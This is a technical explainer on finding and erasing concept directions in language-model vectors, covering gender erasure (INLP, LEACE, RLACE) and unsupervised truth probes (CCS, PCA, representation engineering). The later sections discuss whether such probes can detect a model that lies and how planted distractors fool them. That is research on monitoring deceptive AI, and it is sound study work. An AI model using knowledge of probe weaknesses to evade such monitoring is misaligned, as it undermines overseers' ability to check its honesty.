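A claim to have found a gender direction can mean three things. First, the direction may correlate with gender, so that female and male contexts get different scores. Second, it may hold all the gender information that a linear classifier could extract from the vectors. Third, the model may use it, so that changing a vector along this direction changes the output. Neither of the last two claims implies the other, because a classifier can extract information that doesn't affect the model's output, and the model can use information in ways that no linear classifier could.

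Scoring new words or sentences tests only the first claim. To test the second, researchers remove the direction from every vector and train a new classifier on what remains. To test the third, they run the rest of the model on the altered vectors and compare the output with the original. They can also swap two inputs' components along the direction, which replaces evidence for one gender with evidence for the other instead of only removing it.

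### From 95% to 90%

The LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding* describes a removal experiment on a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. The author trained a linear classifier to distinguish sentences about women from sentences about men, using the vectors between layers 23 and 24. It was right 95% of the time. The author then took the classifier's direction $d$, a unit vector, and replaced each vector $h$ with

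$$h'=h-(h\cdot d-t)\,d$$

where $t$ is the median projection, so that every vector had the same score on $d$. A new classifier trained on the altered vectors still reached 90%, and GPT-2's output hardly changed.

A different direction, found with RLACE, had a much larger effect. RLACE is an adversarial method that trains a classifier to predict gender while adjusting the direction to be removed so that the classifier fails. Removing this direction cut a linear classifier's accuracy to about 50%, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote *she* where *he* was more appropriate. The two directions were 53 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.6).

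The author also measured how strongly GPT-2 preferred one pronoun over the other in the training sentences, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 is the maximum. The original model scored 0.87. Removing the classifier's direction lowered this to 0.82, and removing RLACE's direction lowered it to 0.73. Most of the preference remained even when a linear classifier could no longer detect gender at that layer. The later layers aren't linear, so they may have used information that the classifier couldn't. Swapping the vectors' positions along the direction had a larger effect than removal, lowering the score to 0.68 for the classifier's direction and −0.29 for RLACE's. The negative score means that GPT-2 now tended to choose the wrong pronoun.

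### Why a new classifier can still succeed

An invented example with two entries per vector reproduces the fall from 95% to 90%. The average vector is (0.5, 6.5) for sentences about women and (−0.5, −6.5) for sentences about men. Both entries are normally distributed around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second. The second entry therefore differs more between the groups than the first, but also varies more within them.

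The best linear classifier weights each entry by the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the variance within the groups, so the first entry gets nearly eight times the weight of the second. This classifier has direction of about (0.99, 0.13) and is right 95% of the time. Removing that direction leaves the second entry almost unchanged, and a new classifier can use it to reach 90%. Removing the direction of the mean difference, (1, 13), instead makes the two averages equal, and accuracy falls to 50%.

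Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, give a geometric explanation for support vector machines. Only the points near the gap between the two groups determine the direction, so removing it closes the gap but may leave most of the two groups' points on different sides.

RLACE's first author, who was also first author of an earlier removal method, commented on the GPT-2 post that this had surprised the researchers too. They had started work on RLACE hoping to prove that removing the classifier's direction was optimal. The same approach does work for some other aims. For example, removing the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, reduces their variance as much as removing any single direction can. But removing the direction that best predicts a label is not generally the best way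 to stop other classifiers from predicting it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

One response is to keep removing directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Meade and colleagues later tested on BERT. Each round trains a linear classifier and projects every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero. With two classes, each round removes one direction. The process stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing.

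Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so $n$ rounds remove $n$ dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for 7,500 female-biased, 7,500 male-biased and 7,500 neutral words, labelled by their projection on *he* minus *she*. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling female-biased from male-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. K-means clusters no longer matched the labels, although a profession's nearest neighbours still largely shared its original bias.

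They also compared ten rounds of INLP with removing the difference vectors of all ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used. INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the ten vectors reduced it only to 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the gender subspace has dozens or hundreds of dimensions, many of them hard for people to imagine.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed that fewer directions need to be removed than this suggests. In the same vectors, removing the single mean difference between female and male words cut accuracy to 50.6%. INLP needed 14 rounds to do as well. Removing the mean difference also did less damage, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), compared with 43 for INLP.

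On one test of word similarity, INLP raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, mostly because it reduced the number of dimensions. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues instead removed the mean difference and then 34 random directions, the correlation averaged 0.478. Ravfogel and colleagues had seen the increase as a benefit of removing gender.

### Why it has to be the mean difference

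*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that the mean difference is the direction to remove. The paper calls a property linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction is, and those usually used to train classifiers are convex. The paper's theorem states that a property is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean vector.

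Equal class means are sufficient to prevent a linear predictor from beating a constant guess. Replacing each vector with its class mean can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex and a linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean. If the means are equal, the replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the predictor can only output a constant. The original loss was therefore at least as high as the loss from a constant guess.

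Equal means are also necessary. Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples are female, and start a logistic regression from the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is

$$-p(1-p)\,m$$

where $m$ is the mean difference. Unless $m$ is zero, moving the weights slightly towards $m$ lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant guess.

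If $m$ is the difference between two class means, a linear map $P$ changes it to $Pm$, so the map makes the class linearly unreadable exactly when $Pm=0$. This largely explains the GPT-2 result. If removing one direction by ordinary projection makes gender linearly unreadable, that direction must be the direction of $m$, so RLACE had presumably found a direction close to it. In later experiments, using the mean difference worked nearly as well as RLACE, which can take hours to run.

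The same condition applies to the first principal component $v$ of a set of difference vectors. Removing $v$ leaves a mean difference of

$$m-(m\cdot v)\,v$$

whose length is $\|m\|\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. This is zero only if $v$ is parallel to $m$. Hard debiasing with one principal component therefore erases gender linearly only when PCA returns the mean difference. Removing several components works if $m$ lies in the subspace they span.

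Even a small angle between the removed direction and the mean difference can leave some gender information behind. In the two-entry example, if we pair women's and men's vectors at random and run PCA with within-pair centring, the first component is only 1 degree away from the mean difference. After we remove that component, a new classifier is still right 58% of the time, because the small difference that remains lies in a direction where the vectors vary little.

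The means also have to come from the examples that need protection. Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten difference vectors span a subspace that contains their own average, but not necessarily the mean difference between 7,500 female-biased and 7,500 male-biased words. This is why a classifier could still reach 80.7% accuracy after Ravfogel and colleagues removed all ten.

### Changing the vectors as little as possible

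Many linear maps satisfy $Pm=0$. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance. For two classes, with overall mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it works out as

$$r(x)=x-\frac{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m}\,m$$

Both directions from the GPT-2 puzzle have a role. Every vector moves along $m$, and $\Sigma^{-1}m$, the direction of a least-squares classifier, determines how far it moves.

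Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that projections that remove the same direction lead to the same predictions if one then retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The choice of projection does matter in a language model whose later layers stay fixed, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

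Belrose and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several language models. Like Bhardwaj and colleagues in BERT, they recomputed the directions after each removal. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An orthogonal projection that also guarantees linear erasure raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. The comparison with random directions shows that the model relies on information about parts of speech. But a removal test can exaggerate this reliance, because the projection also damages other information.

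For gender, they applied LEACE to BERT's vectors for short biographies and predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap in how often the classifier correctly identified women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 when they retrained the classifier on the erased vectors. Making gender linearly unreadable overall therefore does not guarantee that a classifier will be equally accurate for women and men within each profession.

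### What remains after linear erasure

Equal means don't imply equal distributions. Suppose all women have a score of 0, while 90% of men have a score of −1 and the other 10% have a score of 9. Both averages are 0, so no linear predictor achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. Yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of people correctly if there are equal numbers of women and men. A linear predictor trained with a convex loss wouldn't find this threshold, but a neural network could easily learn it.

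Real vectors contain such traces. In the GloVe experiments, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP and 81.6% after removing the mean difference. A support vector machine with a curved boundary did no better than chance after INLP, so one classifier's failure to recover gender is weak evidence that the information is gone.

Researchers have since tried to remove nonlinear traces too. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, reduced the accuracy of nonlinear classifiers to near chance by projecting vectors into a much smaller space. Keeping fewer dimensions made the property harder to recover. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, studied how much useful information such methods destroy, and found that the trade-off between erasing the property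 and keeping that information was better in the vectors of more capable models.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this loss further. They trained one network to compress a vector into a code that is statistically independent of gender, and another to rebuild the vector from the code and the gender label. On BERT's vectors for biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell to about 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy at predicting profession stayed at about 74%. At the same level of gender leakage, profession accuracy was only 56% and 61% with two versions of Obliviator. The theoretical guarantee assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the vector, which is false for professions such as nursing.

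A nonlinear method may have less of an advantage when the aim is to change a model's output. Simai and colleagues also steered a language model away from toxic text, comparing methods at settings where the text stayed about equally relevant to the prompt. Their method lowered average toxicity from 0.163 to 0.074. Adding a fixed direction lowered it to 0.076, with slightly less fluent text.

Linear erasure can leave linear traces as well, within subgroups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that erasing an attribute overall conflicts with erasing it within each group when the two are associated. Suppose that 90% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 10% are surgeons, with the opposite shares for men. If gender made no difference to the average vector within either profession, the overall mean difference would be

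$$m=(0.9-0.1)\,(\mu_{\text{nurse}}-\mu_{\text{surgeon}})$$

which isn't zero unless the two professions have the same mean. Erasing gender overall must therefore either remove the linear difference between nurses and surgeons, or leave a difference between women and men within at least one profession to offset it.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on four image models with 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in all four the erased attribute remained linearly detectable within groups. They also stress that LEACE's guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to compute the erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this within-group problem in 2020 and, in some experiments, trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

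### The swapping test

Erasure experiments mostly concern what a classifier can read. To test what a language model uses, Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, an organisation that aims to audit advanced AI models, swapped the gender component between two sentences. In one example, sentence A is *but her favorite color is* and sentence B is *but his favorite color is*. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are their vectors at some layer and $d$ is the proposed gender direction, the mixed vector is

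$$h_{\text{mix}}=(h_A\cdot d)\,d+\big[h_B-(h_B\cdot d)\,d\big]$$

The swapped embedding combines the gender component of A with everything else from B. Fabien made this swap at every position in the sentence and then ran the remaining layers. If $d$ contains all the gender information the model uses, and the sentences differ only in gender, the output should be the same as for A.

The success rate measures how far the output moves from B towards A. For a chosen next word, such as *pink*, it is

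$$\text{success}=\frac{\log p_{\text{mix}}-\log p_B}{\log p_A-\log p_B}$$

where each $p$ is the probability of that word. Suppose that *pink* has a probability of 0.01 after A, 0.0001 after B and 0.001 after the swap. The probability rises tenfold out of a possible hundredfold, so the success rate is 50%. Without the logarithms it would be only 9%. Fabien limited the rate to between 0 and 1, which hides some failures. A swap that raised the probability of *pink* to 0.1, far above its value in A, would still count as a perfect success.

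Fabien found directions using simple sentences such as *She took*, which the model should continue with *her*, and tested them at five layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. An ordinary classifier's direction did badly. RLACE's direction worked on harder sentences, such as those about favourite colours, and to some extent in French. Fabien also used gradient descent to optimise a direction for the swap, and this direction did slightly better than RLACE's. The results for gender in GPT-2 were about the same, except that the classifier's direction did less badly.

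The success in French is good evidence that the direction represents more than a few English pronouns. The directions varied between layers. The difference between the output vectors for *she* and *he* worked on simple tests at the last layer but not in the middle of the model.

### Which concepts suit the test

Gender suits this test unusually well because changing one word can change a sentence's gender and little else, and the change clearly affects the next word. For most concepts, such pairs are hard to write. If the sentences also differ in topic, the mixed vector keeps B's topic, and the success rate will be low even if the direction captures the concept perfectly. Fabien therefore treats the result as a lower bound for such concepts. A direction for the political left and right did not work well, and Fabien could not tell whether the examples were too few or too noisy, or whether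 GPT-J had no such direction.

A high success rate doesn't show that the direction contains only gender, because swapping the entire vector would score 100%: the output would then match A's exactly. Fabien checked for this by testing whether the gender direction also affected sentences about politics and facts. Success on the chosen sentences also doesn't guarantee that the direction will work on others.

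Optimising a direction for the swap may also produce one that the model does not normally use to choose the pronoun. Suppose that sentences about women and men differ by 2 along a direction $u$, which the later layers ignore. All normal sentences have the same component along a perpendicular direction $w$, but changing that component would change the pronoun. Swapping along $(u+w)/\sqrt2$ moves the vector by 1 along $u$ and by 1 along $w$, and the move along $w$ changes the pronoun. Gradient descent could find such a direction because it optimises only the effect on the output.

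Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the optimised direction. It worked much less well on ordinary web text with swapped pronouns and names, where removing the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction also failed to reduce bias consistently on standard benchmarks, so a direction that controls which pronoun a model writes may not control its stereotypes.

Researchers can also test whether a model uses a direction by adding it and comparing the effect with that of a random vector. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports this test on a model that answers questions about images. Adding a female direction to the model's middle layers changed its default answer from male to female, while adding a matched random vector did not.

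### When the model's own direction is unknown

A researcher who adds a gender direction doesn't know which direction the later layers use, or whether they use exactly the property the labels describe. EleutherAI, a research group, published an argument for using the mean difference in this case. The argument assumes that the model extracts the property with a linear function $\beta\cdot x+\alpha$, and that we know only that this function predicts our labels better than a constant guess.

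Any such function must satisfy $\beta\cdot m>0$. Otherwise its average output would be no higher for women than for men, and by the same convexity argument, it couldn't beat a constant guess. Adding the mean difference therefore always raises the output, as intended. For any direction that isn't parallel to $m$, there is some $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot m>0$ for which adding that direction lowers the output.

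One such case occurs in the two-entry example when $\beta=(-5,1)$. The product $\beta\cdot m$ is $-5+13=8$, and with a suitable threshold the function classifies 76% of sentences correctly. Adding the best classifier's direction, (0.99, 0.13), lowers the function's output by about 4.8, towards male. Adding the mean difference, rescaled to length 1, raises it by about 0.6.

This worst-case guarantee covers only the sign of the change. The effect could be tiny, and another direction might work much better for a particular model's $\beta$. The later layers of a language model also aren't linear, so the argument is a reason to try the mean difference first. Experiments are still needed to check whether it changes the output as intended.

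## Finding truth from pairs of statements

Computing a mean difference requires knowing which member of each pair is which. This is easy with *she* and *he* but not with true and false statements, because people may want to check a language model on questions they can't answer themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for a truth direction without labels.

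Burns and colleagues turned each question into a pair of texts that differ only in the answer at the end. For a film review, one text calls the sentiment "positive" and the other calls it "negative". One of the two must be true, but writing the pair doesn't require knowing which. They ran both texts through a language model, took the vector for the last token, usually from the last layer, and subtracted one vector from the other. They describe PCA on these differences as similar in spirit to Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on gender.

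### Why subtracting the mean is right here

The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues normalised the two answer classes separately. They subtracted the average "positive" vector $\mu^+$ from every vector for a text ending in "positive", and the average "negative" vector $\mu^-$ from the others. (They also rescaled the vectors, but found this less important.) The difference for pair $i$ is then

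$$(x_i^+-\mu^+)-(x_i^--\mu^-)=d_i-m$$

This is mean subtraction, the step that can destroy a gender direction. To see why it helps here, write the original difference as

$$d_i=a+s_i t+e_i$$

where $a$ is the shift from the word "negative" to the word "positive", $t$ is the shift from a false statement to a true one, and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. The sign $s_i$ is +1 if "positive" is the correct answer and −1 if it isn't. If each answer is correct half the time, the truth shifts cancel in the average, so the mean difference $m$ is close to $a$. Subtracting it removes the answer word and leaves the truth shift, which changes sign from pair to pair.

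In an invented example with four reviews, the first entry of each vector represents the answer word and the second represents truth.

| Correct answer | "Positive" minus "negative" | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| positive | (6.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| positive | (5.5, 2) | (−0.5, 2) |
| negative | (6.5, −2) | (0.5, −2) |
| negative | (5.5, −2) | (−0.5, −2) |

Without mean subtraction, the mean squares are 36.25 horizontally and 4 vertically, so PCA returns the answer-word direction. This direction accounts for 90% of the total but gives all four reviews a positive score. After mean subtraction, the variances are 0.25 horizontally and 4 vertically, so PCA returns the truth direction. The sign of the score then separates the first two reviews from the last two.

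With gender pairs, the researcher always puts the female word first, so gender has the same sign in every difference and ends up in $m$. Someone who knew the correct answers could do the same with truth by always subtracting the false text from the true one. The answer word would then vary in sign from pair to pair, and the mean difference would be close to $t$, so subtracting it would be a mistake. The right centring depends on how the researcher orders the pairs.

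A shift can be very consistent but unrelated to truth. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared the shift caused by adding any answer to a question with the shift from an incorrect answer to the correct one. The shift from adding an answer was far more consistent across questions, but it did not distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns and colleagues' main method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses a rule of logic instead of PCA. It trains a probe, a small classifier that turns a normalised vector $\tilde x$ into a probability that the text is true:

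$$p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde x+b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities for the two texts in a pair, training minimises the average of

$$\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet this condition by assigning 0.5 to every text, so the second term, the confidence loss, is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

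Neither CCS nor PCA identifies which of the two groups it finds is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy in their tests, which requires the correct answers. With 400 test questions, this rule would give random guessing an average score of about 52%. They also suggested a way to choose without labels, which is to take one statement from each group and join them with "and". One of the two must be false, so the combined statement is false, and the group that contains the model's vector for it should be the false one.

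*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tests six language models on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets. The commonly quoted figures for PCA and the bimodal search come from an earlier version of the paper, and the current version has slightly higher ones.

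| Method | Accuracy, earlier version | Accuracy, current version |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| First principal component of the differences | 69.2% | 70.1% |
| Bimodal search | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Calibrating the model's answers means adjusting them so that the model gives each answer half the time. The bimodal search looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters.

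CCS also worked on questions unlike those used to train it. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other sets. This is good evidence that CCS doesn't just learn something peculiar to one set of questions.

Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS would work even when a model's answers are false. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But using correct answers instead had a similar effect on the models, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. The test therefore doesn't show that CCS can detect when a model is imitating falsehoods or lying.

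### How much the pairs contribute

Emmons argued in 2023 that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the pairs, because PCA and the bimodal search reach 97% and 98% of that accuracy without CCS's special loss. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the simpler methods do, since guessing already gives about 50% accuracy. PCA and the bimodal search achieve 91% and 93% of CCS's improvement over guessing. Emmons suggested that the remaining gap might come from CCS's adjustable threshold $b$, which the other two methods lack.

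PCA also rewards confidence and consistency without being designed to. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the projections of a pair's two normalised vectors on some direction. Both have a mean of zero, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\underbrace{E[X^2]+E[Y^2]}_{\text{confidence}}\;\underbrace{-\,2E[XY]}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The confidence terms are large when the scores are far from zero, and the consistency term is large when the two texts have opposite scores. Scores of 1 and −1 contribute 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, while two scores of 1 contribute 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The first principal component therefore tends to be a direction along which the two texts get large, opposite scores.

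Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b. On five sets of statements where CCS was 87% to 100% accurate, the confidence loss alone gave 81% to 100% accuracy, but the consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%. They explain that the confidence loss favours the directions in which the vectors vary most, and in paired data truth is often one of these.

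However, PCA's first component did far worse than CCS on three of the nine sets when Schouten and Bloem read the vectors at the full stop after the statement. They also tried a method that keeps only the consistency term, $-2E[XY]$, from the formula above.

| Statements about | CCS (median) | First principal component | Consistency term only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of numbers | 92% | 56% | 93% |
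| Cities and countries | 98% | 51% | 99% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 53% | 93% |
| Film reviews | 88% | 87% | 89% |

The differences still encoded truth, but in a later component. The second component was 97% accurate for cities and 92% for Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate for comparisons. In these cases, the confidence terms probably made the first component a high-variance direction unrelated to truth. Emmons's argument therefore holds for the averages in the 2022 study, but good pairs don't guarantee that the first component will encode truth.

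The consistency term also doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth. In COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, the most consistent direction separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones. For example, the possible outcomes of a host serving dinner included the guests being gracious and the guests going hungry. The next most consistent direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

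### Planted distractors

The strongest evidence against reading these directions as truth comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They first proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth, because a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a review has an even number of letters. The probe would give the "positive" text a probability of 1 and the "negative" text 0 when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The proof allows any probe, but CCS normally uses a linear one, which may be unable to represent such a feature, so the proof does not show which features CCS finds in practice.

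To find out, Farquhar and colleagues added distracting features to the texts. They used three language models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and trained each probe from 50 random starting points. In the first experiment, they added *Banana* to the end of both texts for half of the film reviews and *Shed* for the other half. In Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and k-means on the reviews fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means instead separated *Banana* from *Shed*, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

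The extra word survives the subtraction even though both texts in a pair end with it, probably because the answer word changes the vector for *Banana* differently from the vector for *Shed*. The shift $a$ then has two values, and subtracting their average leaves half the gap between them, with opposite signs for the two words.

The second experiment used a more natural distractor. Each text now included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen at random. The three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not the sentiment of the review. Adding a distractor to the earlier formula gives

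$$d_i=a+s_i t+h_i u+e_i$$

where $h_i$ is +1 if Alice says "positive" and −1 if she says "negative", and $u$ is the resulting shift. Mean subtraction removes neither $t$ nor $u$, because both change sign. If we add a third entry of 3, −3, −3 and 3 to the four differences in the example, it has a variance of 9, compared with 4 for truth. PCA then returns Alice's opinion, which matches the correct answer for only two of the four reviews.

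The third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company. In Chinchilla, nearly half of the CCS probes matched Alice's wrong answers on company texts but were accurate on the others. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

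Logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, so the embeddings still contained information about the correct answer. The unsupervised methods found a different feature because it was more prominent.

### Replies and repairs

PCA sometimes found the correct topic despite the distractors, as it did with *Banana* and *Shed* for one set of questions in Chinchilla. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant to distractors, and Farquhar and colleagues had to state Alice's opinion five times to get a clear effect. Their prompt also includes the statement that everyone always copies Alice's answers, which makes her opinion unusually relevant to what comes next.

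Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may not represent Alice's opinion. It could instead distinguish texts that contain the same word, "positive" or "negative", twice from texts that contain both words. The method would still have failed to find truth, but the result would be weaker evidence that such methods can find a character's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge.

Burns argues that only a few features of a model behave like truth, so researchers could solve this kind of problem by listing those features and picking out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. In an accompanying post, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly useful for aligning AI systems, and 70% confident of the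 same for the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes removing the distractor by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. If one cluster contains all the pairs where Alice says "positive", its mean difference is about $a+u$, and subtracting this mean removes the distractor as well as the answer word. This works only if the clusters match the distractor and not the truth.

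Cluster normalisation doesn't make the result independent of the prompt. On a set of common claims, CCS in Mistral-7B was 66% accurate with the default prompt and 73% and 76% accurate with two others. With cluster normalisation, its accuracy was 65%, 74% and 76%. Farquhar and colleagues had found a similar effect in Chinchilla, where telling the model to interpret questions literally improved accuracy on questions about common misconceptions.

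### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on it to measure how robust a model's latent knowledge is. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), 70 of 100 CCS runs on Google's Gemma 3 were at least 90% accurate on held-out factual questions. But the paper also reports that the representations can change during a conversation, so good results on isolated questions may not carry over to a long chat.

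*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test, which used more realistic distractors on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a character's agreement with one of two solutions to a math problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points with extra punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense, which fits the view that prominence determines what these methods find.

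On statements from a fact-checking website, nearly every method matched political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy. The exceptions combined the first 128 or 256 principal components instead of using only the first. Combining components didn't help on a similar task with offensive comments, where the methods tended to detect toxicity even when the prompt was about sexual content.

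Separate normalisation also assumes that both answers are correct about equally often. If "yes" is correct for a share $q$ of the questions, the variance left along the truth direction is

$$4q(1-q)\,\|t\|^2$$

In the four-review example, the variance along the truth direction is 4 when the answers are balanced. If 99% of the answers were "yes", it would fall to 0.16, less than the 0.25 along the other axis, and PCA would no longer return the truth direction. If "yes" is always correct, the true texts are the same as the "yes" texts. Canavan and colleagues point out that normalisation gives the "yes" and "no" texts equal means, so in this case it unintentionally erases truth linearly, which is the effect LEACE is designed to have on a chosen property.

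The experiments only partly support this. When CCS and PCA were trained only on correct solutions to mathematics problems, they did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. But when they were trained only on incorrect solutions, both did at least about as well as with balanced data. Some information could survive mean subtraction if the size of the truth shift varies between solutions, but that doesn't explain why training on correct solutions had such a different effect from training on incorrect ones.

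Imbalance matters in practice because people often want to detect rare events. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data that were 99% or 100% safe. No unsupervised method ranked a malicious example below a safe one more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons scored 87% in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but only 67% in the smaller one.

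The methods also gave overconfident scores on questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements and hoped the judgements would score near the middle. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well but gave the political statements scores that were about as extreme. Without correct answers to check against, a user could not easily notice any of these failures.

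## Principal component or mean difference in large language models

When researchers know which member of each pair expresses a concept, they can find a direction for it by averaging the differences within pairs or by running PCA on them. In large language models, the measured gap between the two methods varies widely across studies. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, scored the mean difference at 0.942 for detecting concepts and PCA on differences at 0.712, while Henry found the two methods only about 0.007 apart. Much of this variation comes from how each study formed its pairs and centred its data.

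### Representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a general procedure for reading concepts such as truthfulness from a model's internal vectors:

1. Put each stimulus, such as a question with an answer, into a template that asks about the concept. The template for truthfulness breaks off at "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
2. Take the vector of the last token, where the model is about to fill in the blank.
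3. Divide the stimuli into pairs, at random by default. Subtract one vector from the other in each pair and rescale the difference to length 1.
4. Run PCA on the differences and keep the first component, which Zou and colleagues call the reading vector.
5. Use a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer.
6. Score new text by its projection on the reading vector.

The procedure typically needs between 5 and 128 stimuli according to the main text, or between 5 and 128 pairs according to the appendix.

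Random pairing means that PCA needs no labels, but it gives up most of the benefit of pairs. Suppose that half the stimuli express the concept and half don't. Let $m$ be the difference between the means of the two halves, and $W$ the covariance matrix within each half. A random pair contains one stimulus of each kind about half the time, so the expected covariance matrix of the differences is

$$2W+\tfrac12\,mm^\top$$

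This is twice the covariance matrix of the stimuli before pairing. Apart from the effect of rescaling, PCA on randomly paired differences therefore estimates the same direction as PCA on the unpaired vectors. Subtracting the mean does little harm because the concept is equally likely to have either sign in a difference. However, PCA may miss the concept if the stimuli vary more in some other respect.

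In an invented example, $m$ is (2, 0), and the stimuli within each half vary only vertically, with a variance of 1.5. If the stimuli are paired at random, their differences have a variance of 2 horizontally and 3 vertically, so PCA returns the wrong axis, the vertical one. If every pair contains one stimulus of each kind, the mean square of the horizontal differences rises to 4 while the vertical one stays at 3, so PCA without mean subtraction returns the horizontal axis. If the two stimuli also share a topic, much of the vertical variation cancels.

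Zou and colleagues got better results when the two stimuli in a pair were similar except for the concept. When they used small random samples, a few runs were much less accurate than the rest because the first component had picked up a superficial feature of the stimuli.

The template probably explains why random pairs work as well as they do. At the end of the template, the vector has to help the model predict a word such as *high* or *low*, so the concept should account for much of the variation there. In a test on how pleasant scenarios are, leaving out the template greatly reduced accuracy.

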